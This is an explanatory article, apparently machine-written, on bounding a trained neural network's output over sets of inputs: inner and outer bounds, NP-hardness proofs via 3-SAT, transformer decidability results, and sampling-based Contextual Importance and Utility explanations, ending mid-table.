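# Bounding a trained neural network's output over ranges of its inputs, and the cost of many discrete inputs

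## What it means to bound a network's output

A trained neural network is a fixed function that takes a list of numbers, such as sensor readings or the coded answers on a loan form, and computes one or more numbers, such as a steering angle or a credit score. Output range analysis is the problem of finding how high and how low an output can go when the inputs may take any values in a stated set. Running the network once gives the output for one combination of input values, and the set usually contains too many combinations to run them all, often infinitely many.

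The most obvious reason to find the range is to check it against safety limits. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) observe in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* that a controller whose output goes out of bounds can lock a robotic arm or push a car's throttle past its rated limit. An engineer who knows the range can catch this at the design stage.

Engineers also want to prove if-then rules, which state that the output lies in a given range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the problems in an annual contest between programs that check such rules. In one set of problems, networks predict the remaining useful life of an aircraft component, and the prediction must stay in an expected interval whenever the sensor inputs stay in theirs. In another,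 networks predict operating points for a power grid, and the programs check whether the worst violation of a voltage or generation limit stays within a tolerance.

The range can also help explain a single decision. If a bank's network has scored an applicant, an analyst can vary only the applicant's income and see how far the score could move. *Explainable AI Without Interpretable Model* (Främling, 2020) uses the width of that range to define a measure called contextual importance.

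### The formal problem

Write f for the function that the network computes and X for the set of allowed inputs. The task is to find two numbers:

- the minimum of f(x) over all x in X
- the maximum of f(x) over all x in X

The output range is the interval between the network's smallest and largest outputs over a set of inputs X. X is often a box, in which each input has its own lower and upper limit. Dutta and colleagues allow X to be any bounded region that linear inequalities can describe. They accept an approximate range that contains every output and extends beyond the true range by at most a chosen tolerance δ at each end.

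Sometimes the analyst lets only a few inputs vary and holds the others at their values in a given case, such as the loan applicant. This is the same problem with a smaller X, so the output range can shrink but not grow.

The same approach works for a network with several outputs. The contest's best-known problems use networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. Each network has five outputs, one per advisory, and chooses the advisory with the lowest output. To prove that it always prefers advisory A to advisory B on X, it is enough to show that the maximum of (output A − output B) over X is below zero. This difference is itself a single-output function.

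### Layers, units and codes

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a vector z, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to every entry, which gives σ(Wz + b). The next layer takes the result as its input. The entries of the vectors computed between the network's input and its output are the hidden units. Training determines W and b, which then stay fixed.

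Most methods for proving properties of networks assume that σ is the ReLU, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A ReLU unit is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative. In any part of the input space where no unit switches between the two, the whole network acts as a single linear function plus a constant. Such a part is called a linear region. Another common choice for σ is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Networks often use it as the last step, to turn a score into a probability. Since the sigmoid always increases, the input with the highest score also has the highest probability, so an analyst can bound the score and then apply the sigmoid to both bounds to get bounds on the probability.

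Categories and words are discrete inputs, meaning that each takes one of a finite list of values, and they must be encoded as numbers before a network can use them. One-hot coding represents a choice among k values as k numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0, so "green" out of red, green and blue becomes (0, 1, 0). A language model takes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each one. With either encoding, X is a set of separate points, and the outputs can have gaps between them too. The output range doesn't show these gaps, because it records only the lowest and highest outputs.

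### A running example

The following function is small enough to work out by hand, which makes it a convenient test for any bounding method:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 both in [−1, 1].

The network has one hidden layer of two ReLU units, and the last layer adds their outputs. Each unit is either on or off, so there are four cases.

| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | y equals | Values of y |
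|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or more | 0 or more | 2·x1 | 0 to 2 |
| 0 or more | negative | x1 + x2 | 0 to just under 2 |
| negative | 0 or more | x1 − x2 | 0 to just under 2 |
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, x1 is at least as large as the absolute value of x2, so x1 lies between 0 and 1 and y lies between 0 and 2. In the second case, x1 is smaller than x2, which is at most 1, so their sum is below 2. The third case is the mirror image of the second. The true range is therefore [0, 2]. The output is 2 wherever x1 = 1, and it is 0 over a triangle on the other side of the box.

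Holding x1 fixed changes the range of y, and the value chosen for x1 determines how much x2 affects y. With x1 held at 0, y is the absolute value of x2 and its range is [0, 1]. If x1 is held at 1 instead, x2 has no effect and y is always 2.

### Inner estimates and outer bounds

For large networks, the exact range can be infeasible to compute. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, recall that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. In practice, a method guaranteed to settle every question may need time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Most work therefore approximates the range, either from the inside or from the outside.

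An inner estimate is a range built from observed outputs. Suppose an analyst runs the example at (0.5, 0.5), (0, 0.8) and (−0.5, 0.2) and gets outputs of 1, 0.8 and 0. The inner estimate is then [0, 1]. An inner estimate can be too narrow, as this one is, but never too wide, because the network produces both ends. A better search can improve the estimate, but the result is still an inner estimate. In *A Simple Algorithm for Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, Rojas, Espinoza and colleagues (2026) use simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local peak. They prove that the search converges to the true extremes in the long run, but after any finite number of steps it gives only the best output found so far.

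An outer bound is a range that provably contains every possible output. In the example, neither x1 + x2 nor x1 − x2 can exceed 2, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 2, and y lies in [0, 4]. This bound is valid but wider than necessary, because the two units cannot both reach 2 at the same input.

Together the two enclose the true range:

outer low ≤ true minimum ≤ inner low ≤ inner high ≤ true maximum ≤ outer high.

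Here both lower ends are 0, so the minimum is 0. The maximum is between 1 and 4, and running the network once more, at (1, 0), narrows that to between 2 and 4.

The gap matters when there is a limit to check. The outer bound, [0, 4], proves that y never exceeds 5, and a single observed output of 1 refutes the claim that y never exceeds 0.5. The claim that y never exceeds 3 is true, but neither the observed range, [0, 2], nor the outer bound is enough to decide it. When an outer bound crosses the limit, the excess may come from the network or from slack in the bound, which *UR4NNV* (2024) calls the "Unknown dilemma". A method is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true (*No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025). Checking a limit against an outer bound is sound, but it is incomplete unless the bound is exact.

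All of this assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier contests accepted counterexamples that broke a rule only within a small tolerance, so one program could prove a rule while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 contest rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output meets the conditions for a counterexample only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the result still earns points but no longer invalidates another program's proof. Very close to the end of a range, the answer can still depend on which software runs the network.

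### Why a gradient does not settle the range

The gradient of f at a point lists how fast the output changes as each input moves slightly away from that point. It takes little compute, but for a ReLU network it describes only the linear region around the point. An input whose entry is zero can still affect the output in other regions.

In the running example, both units are off at (−0.5, 0) and the gradient is (0, 0), yet raising x1 to 1 increases the output from 0 to 2. At (0.5, 0) the gradient is (2, 0). Extending that slope across the box would give a range of [−2, 2], whose minimum is wrong. It would also make x2 seem irrelevant, although moving x2 alone to 1 increases the output from 1 to 1.5.

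*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an even smaller case, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, so its gradient at x = 2 is zero. Smooth functions behave similarly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1.

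Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input to the input of interest. The scores sum to the difference between the two outputs, which fixes both of these cases. They still do not give the output's range, because its extremes need not be at either end of the line. In the running example, if x1 stays at 0 and x2 moves from −1 to 1, the output falls from 1 to 0 and returns to 1, yet every score is zero. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For a family of methods that includes integrated gradients, and for reasonably flexible models, the scores alone cannot in general beat random guessing about how the output responds when an input changes. They find that running the model many times, which amounts to building an inner estimate,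 can do better.

Gradients are still a good way to find high outputs. Dutta and colleagues follow the gradient uphill until the output stops rising, at some value u, and then have a solver check whether any allowed input reaches u + δ. If one does, they restart the climb from that input. If none does, the true maximum lies between u and u + δ.

### Inputs that never occur

The minimum and maximum cover every point in X, including points that would never occur in practice. A box is especially likely to include such points because it lets each input vary independently of the others. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy status. If the two are shuffled independently, the model has to make predictions for pregnant men. One-hot codes have the same problem. Ten positions that can each be 0 or 1 allow 1,024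 patterns, of which only ten represent a category.

A network's output for such inputs is largely an accident of training. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) notes that models fitted to the same data, with similarly good test results, give different outputs where there was no training data. Hooker and Mentch show the effect in a simulation with ten features, two of them strongly correlated. Shuffling one feature at a time made random forests and neural networks appear to rely more on the correlated pair than on three other features with the same true weight. An output range should be more sensitive to this effect than their measure, which averages over many inputs, because a single unusual input can determine an end of the range.

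The limits on X also matter, because without limits on x1 in the running example, y would have no maximum. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that, under a mild condition, scaling up almost any input makes a ReLU classifier's confidence in some class approach 100%. The theorem applies only to unbounded input spaces, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have limits.

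Including unrealistic inputs can make an inner estimate wrong, but a proven bound still holds. Suppose x1 never exceeds 0.5 in practice, so the output range over realistic inputs is [0, 1.5]. The bound [0, 2], proved for the whole box, is still valid for these inputs, though loose. But the output of 2 observed at (1, 0) no longer belongs in an inner estimate, because no realistic input produces it.

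Some of the unwanted inputs are easy to remove. Främling suggests correcting invalid one-hot patterns and discarding test inputs that lie too far from any training example. In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) train a second model of which inputs are typical, then restrict X to those. They looked for images that a digit classifier labels 0 or 9 with low confidence. An ordinary search returned meaningless noise, while the restricted search returned counterexamples from within the data distribution. The guarantee then depends on the second model's accuracy, and Hein and colleagues cite evidence that such models can assign high likelihood to inputs from outside their class.

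There are also reasons to include unrealistic inputs. A broken sensor can send a combination of readings that no working sensor would, and Främling points out that deliberately testing unrealistic inputs may expose inconsistencies in what the model has learned.

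## Why checking every combination of discrete inputs fails

When every input is discrete, the allowed set X has finitely many points, so running the network on every combination of values and keeping the lowest and highest outputs gives the exact output range. This fails in practice because there are too many combinations. If the first input has k1 possible values, the second k2, and so on, there are k1 × k2 × … combinations.

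| Inputs | Combinations | Time at a million evaluations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 binary inputs | 1,048,576 | 1 second |
| 10 inputs with five values each | 9,765,625 | 10 seconds |
| 10 words with seven options each | 282,475,249 | 5 minutes |
| 3 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 1.25 × 10^14 | 4 years |
| 50 binary inputs | about 1.1 × 10^15 | 36 years |

If the network is large enough to take a hundredth of a second per run, checking the ten words alone takes 33 days. Each extra binary input doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more in the same time.

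Checking only some of the combinations can miss the maximum or minimum output, because a single combination may produce it. For example, a network with 50 binary inputs that computes ReLU(x1 + … + x50 − 49) outputs 1 when every input is 1, and 0 for every other combination. A billion random tests have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of finding that one combination, even though the maximum is easy to see from the weights.

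### A single linear unit

The maximum and minimum of a single linear unit can always be found by reading its weights. Its output is y = b + w1·x1 + … + wn·xn, so each input adds its own term regardless of the other inputs' values. With binary inputs, the output is largest when every input with a positive weight is 1 and the rest are 0, and smallest when those values are swapped. Finding these settings for 50 binary inputs takes 50 sign checks. For y = 2 + 3·x1 − 4·x2 + x3, the maximum is 6, at (1, 0, 1), and the minimum is −2, at (0, 1, 0).

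Categorical inputs work the same way. With one-hot coding, each value of an input has its own weight, so the best value is the one with the largest weight. Ten inputs with five values each have 9,765,625 combinations but only 50 weights to compare. If the input is a word with an embedding, the unit turns each word's embedding into a single number, and the best word is the one with the largest number. The same method works if a sigmoid or a ReLU follows the unit, since neither function ever decreases.

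Depth alone does not cause difficulty either, because a stack of purely linear layers is itself a linear function. For continuous inputs, Bollig (2026) notes in *Verification of Neural Networks* that without nonlinear functions, checking whether some allowed input gives an output within stated limits is a linear program, a problem with only linear equations and inequalities. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

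The shortcut for discrete inputs works only if they vary independently. If each input has a cost and the total must stay within a budget, maximising even one linear unit is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

### How a hidden layer couples the inputs

Hidden units can make the best value of one input depend on another. Consider this network with two binary inputs:

y = 1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) + 3·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

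The output is 1 at (0, 0), 0 at (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 2 at (1, 1). Raising x1 from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1 when x2 is 0 but raises it by 2 when x2 is 1. Because the direction of the effect depends on x2, the analyst cannot choose the x1 that maximizes or minimizes the output without knowing x2.

A search that starts at (0, 0) and changes one input at a time stops immediately because either change lowers the output, even though changing both inputs would double it. With two inputs, trying all four combinations easily fixes this. In a larger network, each hidden unit can couple a different group of inputs, and a choice that raises one unit's contribution can lower another's.

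### A proof of hardness for binary inputs

Such conflicts can encode any instance of 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses. Each clause joins three literals with "or", and a literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, translate such formulas into networks. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that the literal X has the value x and the literal "not X" has the value 1 − x. Each clause becomes

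1 − ReLU(1 − sum of its literals).

If no literal is true, the sum is 0 and the clause's value is 1 − 1 = 0. If one, two or three are true, the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause's value is exactly 1. The network adds these values, so on binary inputs its output equals the number of true clauses.

Bollig's lecture notes work through a formula with three clauses: (X1 or X2 or X3), (not X1 or X2 or not X3), and (not X2 or X3 or X4). After simplification, the network for it is

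y = 3 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3) − ReLU(x1 − x2 + x3 − 1) − ReLU(x2 − x3 − x4).

With all four inputs at 0, the first clause is false and y = 2. Changing x1 to 1 makes every clause true and raises y to 3.

For a formula with m clauses, the network's maximum output over binary inputs is therefore m exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The network has one hidden layer with one unit per clause and is quick to construct. An algorithm that quickly found the maximum of every such network would also quickly solve 3-SAT.

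Computer scientists do not expect such an algorithm to exist. 3-SAT is NP-complete, meaning that it is both in NP and NP-hard. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. For 3-SAT, the certificate is a satisfying assignment. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem or proved that none exists.

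Accepting an approximate answer does not help in the worst case. The maximum is either m or at most m − 1, so an upper bound that exceeds it by less than 1 is enough to determine whether the formula is satisfiable. Bounding these networks is therefore just as hard with the tolerance δ that Dutta and colleagues allow, for any δ below 1. A relative tolerance does not help either. Subtracting m − 1 from the output and applying one more ReLU makes the maximum 1 for satisfiable formulas and 0 for all others, so even an estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of a thousand of the maximum would distinguish the two cases.

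To prove that the output can reach m, one only has to run the network on an input that reaches it, so an inner estimate of the range comes with its own proof. Proving that the output stays below m means excluding every assignment, and nobody knows a certificate for this that is always short. Bollig shows that proving that no input violates a property is coNP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. A tight outer bound may therefore require a very long proof.

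### Why continuous inputs need a further device

The argument so far relies on every input being exactly 0 or 1. If the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, setting them all to 1/2 gives every literal the value 1/2. The sum for each clause is then 1.5, and every clause has the value 1, whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

The smallest example has three variables and all eight clauses that contain each variable once, negated or not. Every true-or-false assignment makes exactly one of these clauses false, so the output is 7 for all eight binary inputs. The output at (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) is 8. Replacing the binary inputs with the box around them widens the output range from the single value 7 to the interval [7, 8].

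Linear constraints on the inputs cannot exclude the value 1/2. Any set they define that contains both 0 and 1 also contains everything in between. The network itself has to detect inputs that are not 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues added a small group of units for each input, which computes

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

for a very small ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. They argued that this holds only if x is within ε of 0 or 1.

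It does not, as Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, and their extended version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), explain. At x = 2ε both ReLUs output 0, which satisfies the requirement. In fact every x from 0 to 1 satisfies it, including 1/2. Their replacement is

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which is the distance from x to 1/2, minus 1/2. It equals 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues had also repaired this step, in a different way, in a later version of their own paper.

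The second gap was in the proof that the problem is in NP. The original proof used the input itself as the certificate, without showing that its numbers could always be short enough to write down and check in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off state of each ReLU. Once these states are fixed, a linear program can find a suitable input or show that none exists. A standard theorem about linear programs also gives the missing limit on the length of the numbers. The original conclusion that the problem is NP-complete still holds.

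Sälzer and Lange also show how little a network needs for the problem to be hard. One hidden layer and one output are enough. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, they let each input vary over [0, 1] and use 2n + m hidden units to compute

y = sum over inputs of [ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2)] − sum over clauses of ReLU(1 − sum of literals).

The first sum is at most n/2, and reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum is 0 only if every clause has the value 1. So the maximum of y over the box is n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. In the example with eight clauses, y is 0 at the centre of the box and 1/2 at each corner, and it never reaches 3/2.

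The proof also does not depend on unusual weights. Sälzer and Lange obtain the same hardness for networks whose weights and constants can only be zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number, whatever those two numbers are. They conclude that practical networks easily meet the requirements. So a rule such as "use only one hidden layer" cannot by itself guarantee an efficient answer.

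Bollig considers logical statements about networks that may use three smooth functions: the sigmoid, the similar function tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU. It is still not even known whether any algorithm, however slow, can decide whether such statements are true. This problem is equivalent to a question about the exponential function that the logician Alfred Tarski posed.

### Networks with few hidden units or few inputs

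For continuous inputs, having few hidden units makes the problem easier. A network with h ReLUs has at most 2^h on/off patterns, and checking each pattern takes one linear program. Sälzer and Lange note that if h stays below a fixed limit, the total time is polynomial however many inputs there are.

Discrete inputs break this argument, because the best point in a linear program usually has fractional coordinates. If some variables must be whole numbers, Dutta and colleagues point out, the best known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. Two hidden units are already enough for hardness. Let s = a1·x1 + … + an·xn, where the inputs are binary and the weights are positive whole numbers, and let the network compute

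y = −ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s).

This is minus the distance between s and the target t. The maximum is 0 exactly when some subset of the weights adds up to t, and deciding whether such a subset exists is another NP-complete problem. With weights 3, 5, 8 and 13 and a target of 17, the closest sums are 16 and 18, so the maximum is −1. The problem is hard only when the weights have many digits. When the weights are small whole numbers, s can take only a few values, and an algorithm can list the reachable sums by adding one input at a time.

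The problem remains hard even with few inputs if each has many possible values. This follows from the multicoloured clique problem. Given k teams and a list of pairs of people who work well together, the task is to pick one person from each team so that every two people picked are a pair on the list.

A network can represent this with one categorical input per team, in one-hot coding. It has a hidden unit ReLU(a + b − 1) for each pair on the list whose members come from different teams, where a and b are the one-hot entries for those two people. The unit outputs 1 if both are chosen and 0 otherwise. The sum of these units reaches k(k − 1)/2 exactly when every pair of chosen people works well together.

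Checking every choice takes time that grows like the team size to the power k. A better algorithm might lower the exponent by a constant factor, but the exponent must still grow in proportion to k in the worst case if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This widely used assumption states that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. For k words with many options each, the worst-case time therefore still grows much as it does when trying every combination.

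Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) encode the same problem in a network with continuous inputs in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. They give each person a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs have the same sum, and use one real-valued input per team. One set of hidden units adds a spike of height 1 wherever an input matches a team member's number. Another set adds a spike of height 1 wherever the sum of two inputs matches a pair on the list. With k teams, the network's maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if a suitable choice exists, and at least 1 lower if not.

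The most direct exact method visits every linear region of the network and solves a linear program in each. For d inputs and L hidden layers of at most n units, the number of regions grows at most like n^(dL). With five inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units, that gives 50^10, or about 10^17. If the number of inputs and the depth are both fixed, the method takes polynomial time, but the exponent can be very large. Froese and colleagues prove that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, the exponent must grow in proportion to the number of inputs. The same limit applies to approximating the maximum within any fixed factor.

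If the number of layers can grow, deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is NP-hard, even for a network with a single continuous input.

### Results for transformers

Most language models are transformers. A transformer computes a vector for each token in a text, using a step called attention to combine information from other tokens. The length of the text can vary, which adds to the number of combinations.

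*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding, for a transformer that maps a text to a single number, whether any text produces the output 1. The problem is undecidable for an idealised model common in theoretical work, meaning no algorithm can answer correctly for every such transformer. It remains undecidable when the number of bits per calculation grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

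A maximum text length makes the problem decidable, since there are then finitely many texts. If the problem's description grows at least in line with the permitted length, the problem is NP-complete, with a suitable text as the certificate. If the maximum is written as an ordinary number, a few digits can permit an enormous text, and the problem becomes complete for NEXPTIME, the class in which certificates can be exponentially long. NEXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Limiting the precision of the arithmetic makes the problem decidable even without a length limit, but the problem can still be NEXPTIME-hard.

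Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, analyse a related model in which each attention step selects exactly one position in the text. They find that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that some cases need memory exponential in the transformer's size. This is because a small transformer can check whether a text is a correct count up to a huge number. The length of the shortest text it accepts can be doubly exponential in the transformer's size, on the order of 2^(2^N), which is already about 1.8 × 10^19 at N = 6. Testing every short text would then find no accepted text, even though one exists.

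No text of that length fits into a working language model, so the NP-complete case with a length limit is closer to practice. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) also shows that, given a transformer and example tasks with desired answers, it is NP-complete to decide whether some polynomial-length prompt of ordinary tokens achieves a chosen level of performance. Only the prompt varies, so this too is a search over discrete inputs for an extreme value.

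### What worst-case hardness leaves open

These theorems show that, under the usual assumptions, no efficient method works for every network in a given class. The proofs use networks built to encode a puzzle. The theorems do not show that a particular trained network's range is hard to find, or how often training produces such a network. They also describe only how the work grows with the size of the problem. A network with 20 binary inputs may encode a difficult formula, but running it about a million times, once for each input combination, still gives its exact range.

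In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues tested networks for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLU units each, which in principle allows up to 2^300 on/off patterns. Their solver splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary, and the longest chain of splits was always well below 300. The running time also depended heavily on the range of inputs allowed. For one test point, proving that no change of up to 0.01 in the inputs would alter the network's advice took 6 seconds, while proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took 14,560 seconds, or about four hours.

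Some networks have a structure that makes their output range easy to find, even with many discrete inputs. Suppose a ReLU network has only binary inputs and none of its weights are negative. Raising an input can then never lower the output, so running the network once with every input at 0 and once with every input at 1 gives the exact minimum and maximum.

The search also gets smaller when several binary inputs share the same weight into each first-layer unit, because the output then depends on how many of them are 1, not on which ones. The two-input network used earlier to show coupling has this property, so three cases cover its four combinations. With 20 such inputs, 21 runs cover all 1,048,576 combinations.

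## Estimating the range by sampling, and the explanations built on it

The simplest way to estimate an output range is to run the network on N randomly chosen inputs and keep the lowest and highest outputs. This takes N runs regardless of how many input combinations exist, and it doesn't require access to the weights. The result is an inner estimate, meaning that the true range contains it.

Sampling is more likely to miss an extreme when a smaller share of the inputs produces it. If a random input has probability p of producing an output close to the maximum, then N independent draws all miss such outputs with probability (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.0001 and N = 1,000, that probability is about 90%. Reducing it to 5% takes about 3/p draws, which is 30,000 here.

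With discrete inputs, the network may reach its maximum output at only one combination. Twenty binary inputs have 1,048,576 combinations, so a random sample of 1,000 distinct combinations has about a 0.1% chance of including that maximum.

Sampling can still bound the share of inputs that give an output above the highest one observed. After N draws, that share is at most about 3/N, with 95% confidence. For N = 1,000, this is 0.3%, or about 3,100 of the 1,048,576 combinations. The bound holds for any network, but it doesn't limit how high those 3,100 outputs can go.

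### Searching uphill from the samples

Local search starts at a sampled input and keeps moving to a nearby input with a higher output. It can follow the gradient when the inputs are continuous, or change one input at a time when they are discrete. It finds the maximum from any starting point that leads there, and those points often cover far more of the input set than the maximum itself.

In the running example, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), the maximum is 2. Only about 2.6% of the box gives an output above 1.9, so 100 random points have a 7% chance of missing that part. A climb that stays inside the box reaches exactly 2 from any point where at least one unit is active, which covers three quarters of the box. In the remaining quarter, both units are off, so the gradient is zero and the climb cannot start. Five climbs from random points all fail about 0.1% of the time.

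Flat regions can also cover almost all of the input space. In the earlier network with 50 binary inputs, ReLU(x1 + … + x50 − 49), a search that changes one input at a time finds the maximum only if it starts there or at one of its 50 neighbours.

Rojas and colleagues use simulated annealing to search for the minimum output. Each step adds normally distributed noise to the current input and reflects the result back into the box if it falls outside. The search moves to the new input if its output is lower. If the output is higher by Δ, the search moves there with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T shrinks as the search goes on. The search accepts an increase of 2 about 14% of the time at T = 1 and almost never at T = 0.1. Running the same search on the negated output gives the maximum.

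The convergence proof applies to continuous networks on a box and gives no rate of convergence. Rojas and colleagues explain that the rate would depend on features of the network's surface that a search cannot measure without access to the network's internals. Plain random sampling also converges to the true extremes, so any advantage of annealing has to be shown by its performance in practice.

The evidence for that is modest. Rojas and colleagues trained networks to imitate three test functions with two or three inputs, and report that the search approached each function's known minimum. But a trained network's minimum can differ from that of the function it imitates. The network imitating the Ackley function had an average error of about 1.0, so we can't tell from this test precisely how close the search came to the network's own minimum. With so few inputs, they could have checked by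 evaluating the network on a fine grid. The method also needs a different kind of step for categories, since adding a little noise to a category is meaningless.

### Contextual Importance and Utility

Contextual importance, the measure based on the width of a range, belongs to a method for explaining individual decisions. This is Contextual Importance and Utility (CIU), which the computer scientist Kary Främling proposed in 1995, according to *Contextual Importance and Utility* (Främling, 2022). The analyst chooses one or more inputs to vary and holds the rest at their values in the case at hand. Let y be the current output, and let Cmin and Cmax be the lowest and highest outputs that the chosen inputs can produce. Let absmin and absmax be the limits of the output in general, such as 0 and 1 for a probability. Then

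contextual importance: CI = (Cmax − Cmin) / (absmax − absmin)

contextual utility: CU = (y − Cmin) / (Cmax − Cmin).

CI is the share of the output's full range that the chosen inputs can cover. CU is the position of the current output within the part they cover, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top.

Främling's 2020 paper illustrates this with y = (√x1 + x2²)/2, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. At (0.1, 0.2) the output is 0.178.

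- Varying x1 alone moves the output between 0.02 and 0.52. Its CI is 0.5 and its CU is (0.178 − 0.02)/0.5 = 0.316.
- Varying x2 alone moves the output between 0.158 and 0.658. Its CI is also 0.5, but its CU is only (0.178 − 0.158)/0.5 = 0.04.

The two inputs are equally important, but the current value of x1 is more favourable than that of x2, even though it is smaller. The gradient is 0.79 for x1 and 0.2 for x2, which would make x1 more important.

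Even exact ranges can give an unhelpful explanation if the inputs vary one at a time. Främling's 2022 paper gives the example of the logical function OR, which outputs 1 if at least one of two binary inputs is 1. At (1, 1), changing one input leaves the output at 1, so each input has a CI of 0 and an undefined CU of 0/0. A list of these single-input scores would give no reason for the output, but varying both inputs together gives a CI of 1.

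### What 1,000 samples found for one flower

Främling also applied CIU to a network that assigns irises to three species from four measurements, with N = 1,000 samples for each range. For one flower, the network's outputs were 0.830 for Virginica, 0.158 for Versicolor and 0.012 for Setosa. The table gives the published CI and CU for the Virginica output, y. The output's full range is 0 to 1, so the lowest output found is y − CI × CU and the highest is y + CI × (1 − CU). The last two columns give these calculated values.

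| Inputs varied | CI | CU | Lowest found | Highest found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0.309 | 0.990 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Sepal width | 0.278 | 0.880 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Petal length | 0.638 | 0.995 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Petal width | 0.448 | 0.729 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Both sepal measurements | 0.399 | 0.910 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Both petal measurements | 0.903 | 0.809 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| All four | 0.920 | 0.886 | 0.01 | 0.93 |

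Petal length is the most important single measurement, and its value is almost the best possible for Virginica. For Versicolor, petal length has nearly the same CI (0.640), but its CU is 0.008, so the same value is almost the worst possible. This difference clearly explains why the network chose Virginica over Versicolor.

The last row contains a sampling error. Varying all four measurements includes leaving some unchanged, so the true range for all four must contain every other range in the table. Yet the highest output found was 0.93 with all four varying, compared with 0.95 for petal width alone and 1.00 for the two petal measurements. The search missed the higher outputs because a thousand random points, though enough to cover a line closely, lie far apart in a four-dimensional box. Carrying over the extremes from the smaller searches would have corrected the error without extra runs.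 With 1.00 as the top of the range, CI rises from 0.92 to 0.99 and CU falls from 0.89 to 0.83.

A range that is too narrow generally makes CI too low. Missing the maximum makes CU too high, so the current values look more favourable than they are, while missing the minimum makes CU too low. If every sample happens to give the same output, CI is 0 and the input appears not to matter.

### The estimator in py-ciu

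The Python package py-ciu chooses its samples more carefully. *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python* (Främling, 2024), which dates the first presentation of CIU to 1992, describes its default estimator. It builds a list of samples in five steps:

1. List every combination of values of the chosen categorical features.
2. List every combination of the lowest and highest values of the chosen numerical features.
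3. Pair every entry in the categorical list with every entry in the numerical list.
4. If this gives fewer samples than requested (100 by default), add random ones.
5. Add the current case.

The package then runs the model on every sample and keeps the lowest and highest outputs.

If all the chosen features are categorical, the result is exact, because the list contains every possibility. For numerical features, the end values are enough if raising any one feature, with the others fixed, never makes the output switch between rising and falling. Otherwise the minimum or maximum can lie between the end values, where only random samples can find it. In the running example with x1 held at 0, both end values of x2 give 1, and the minimum of 0 lies halfway between them.

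The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. With c categorical features of k values each, the categorical list has k^c entries, and with n numerical features, the list of end values has 2^n. Pairing every entry in one list with every entry in the other gives k^c · 2^n combinations.

| Chosen features | Categorical combinations | End-value combinations | Samples |
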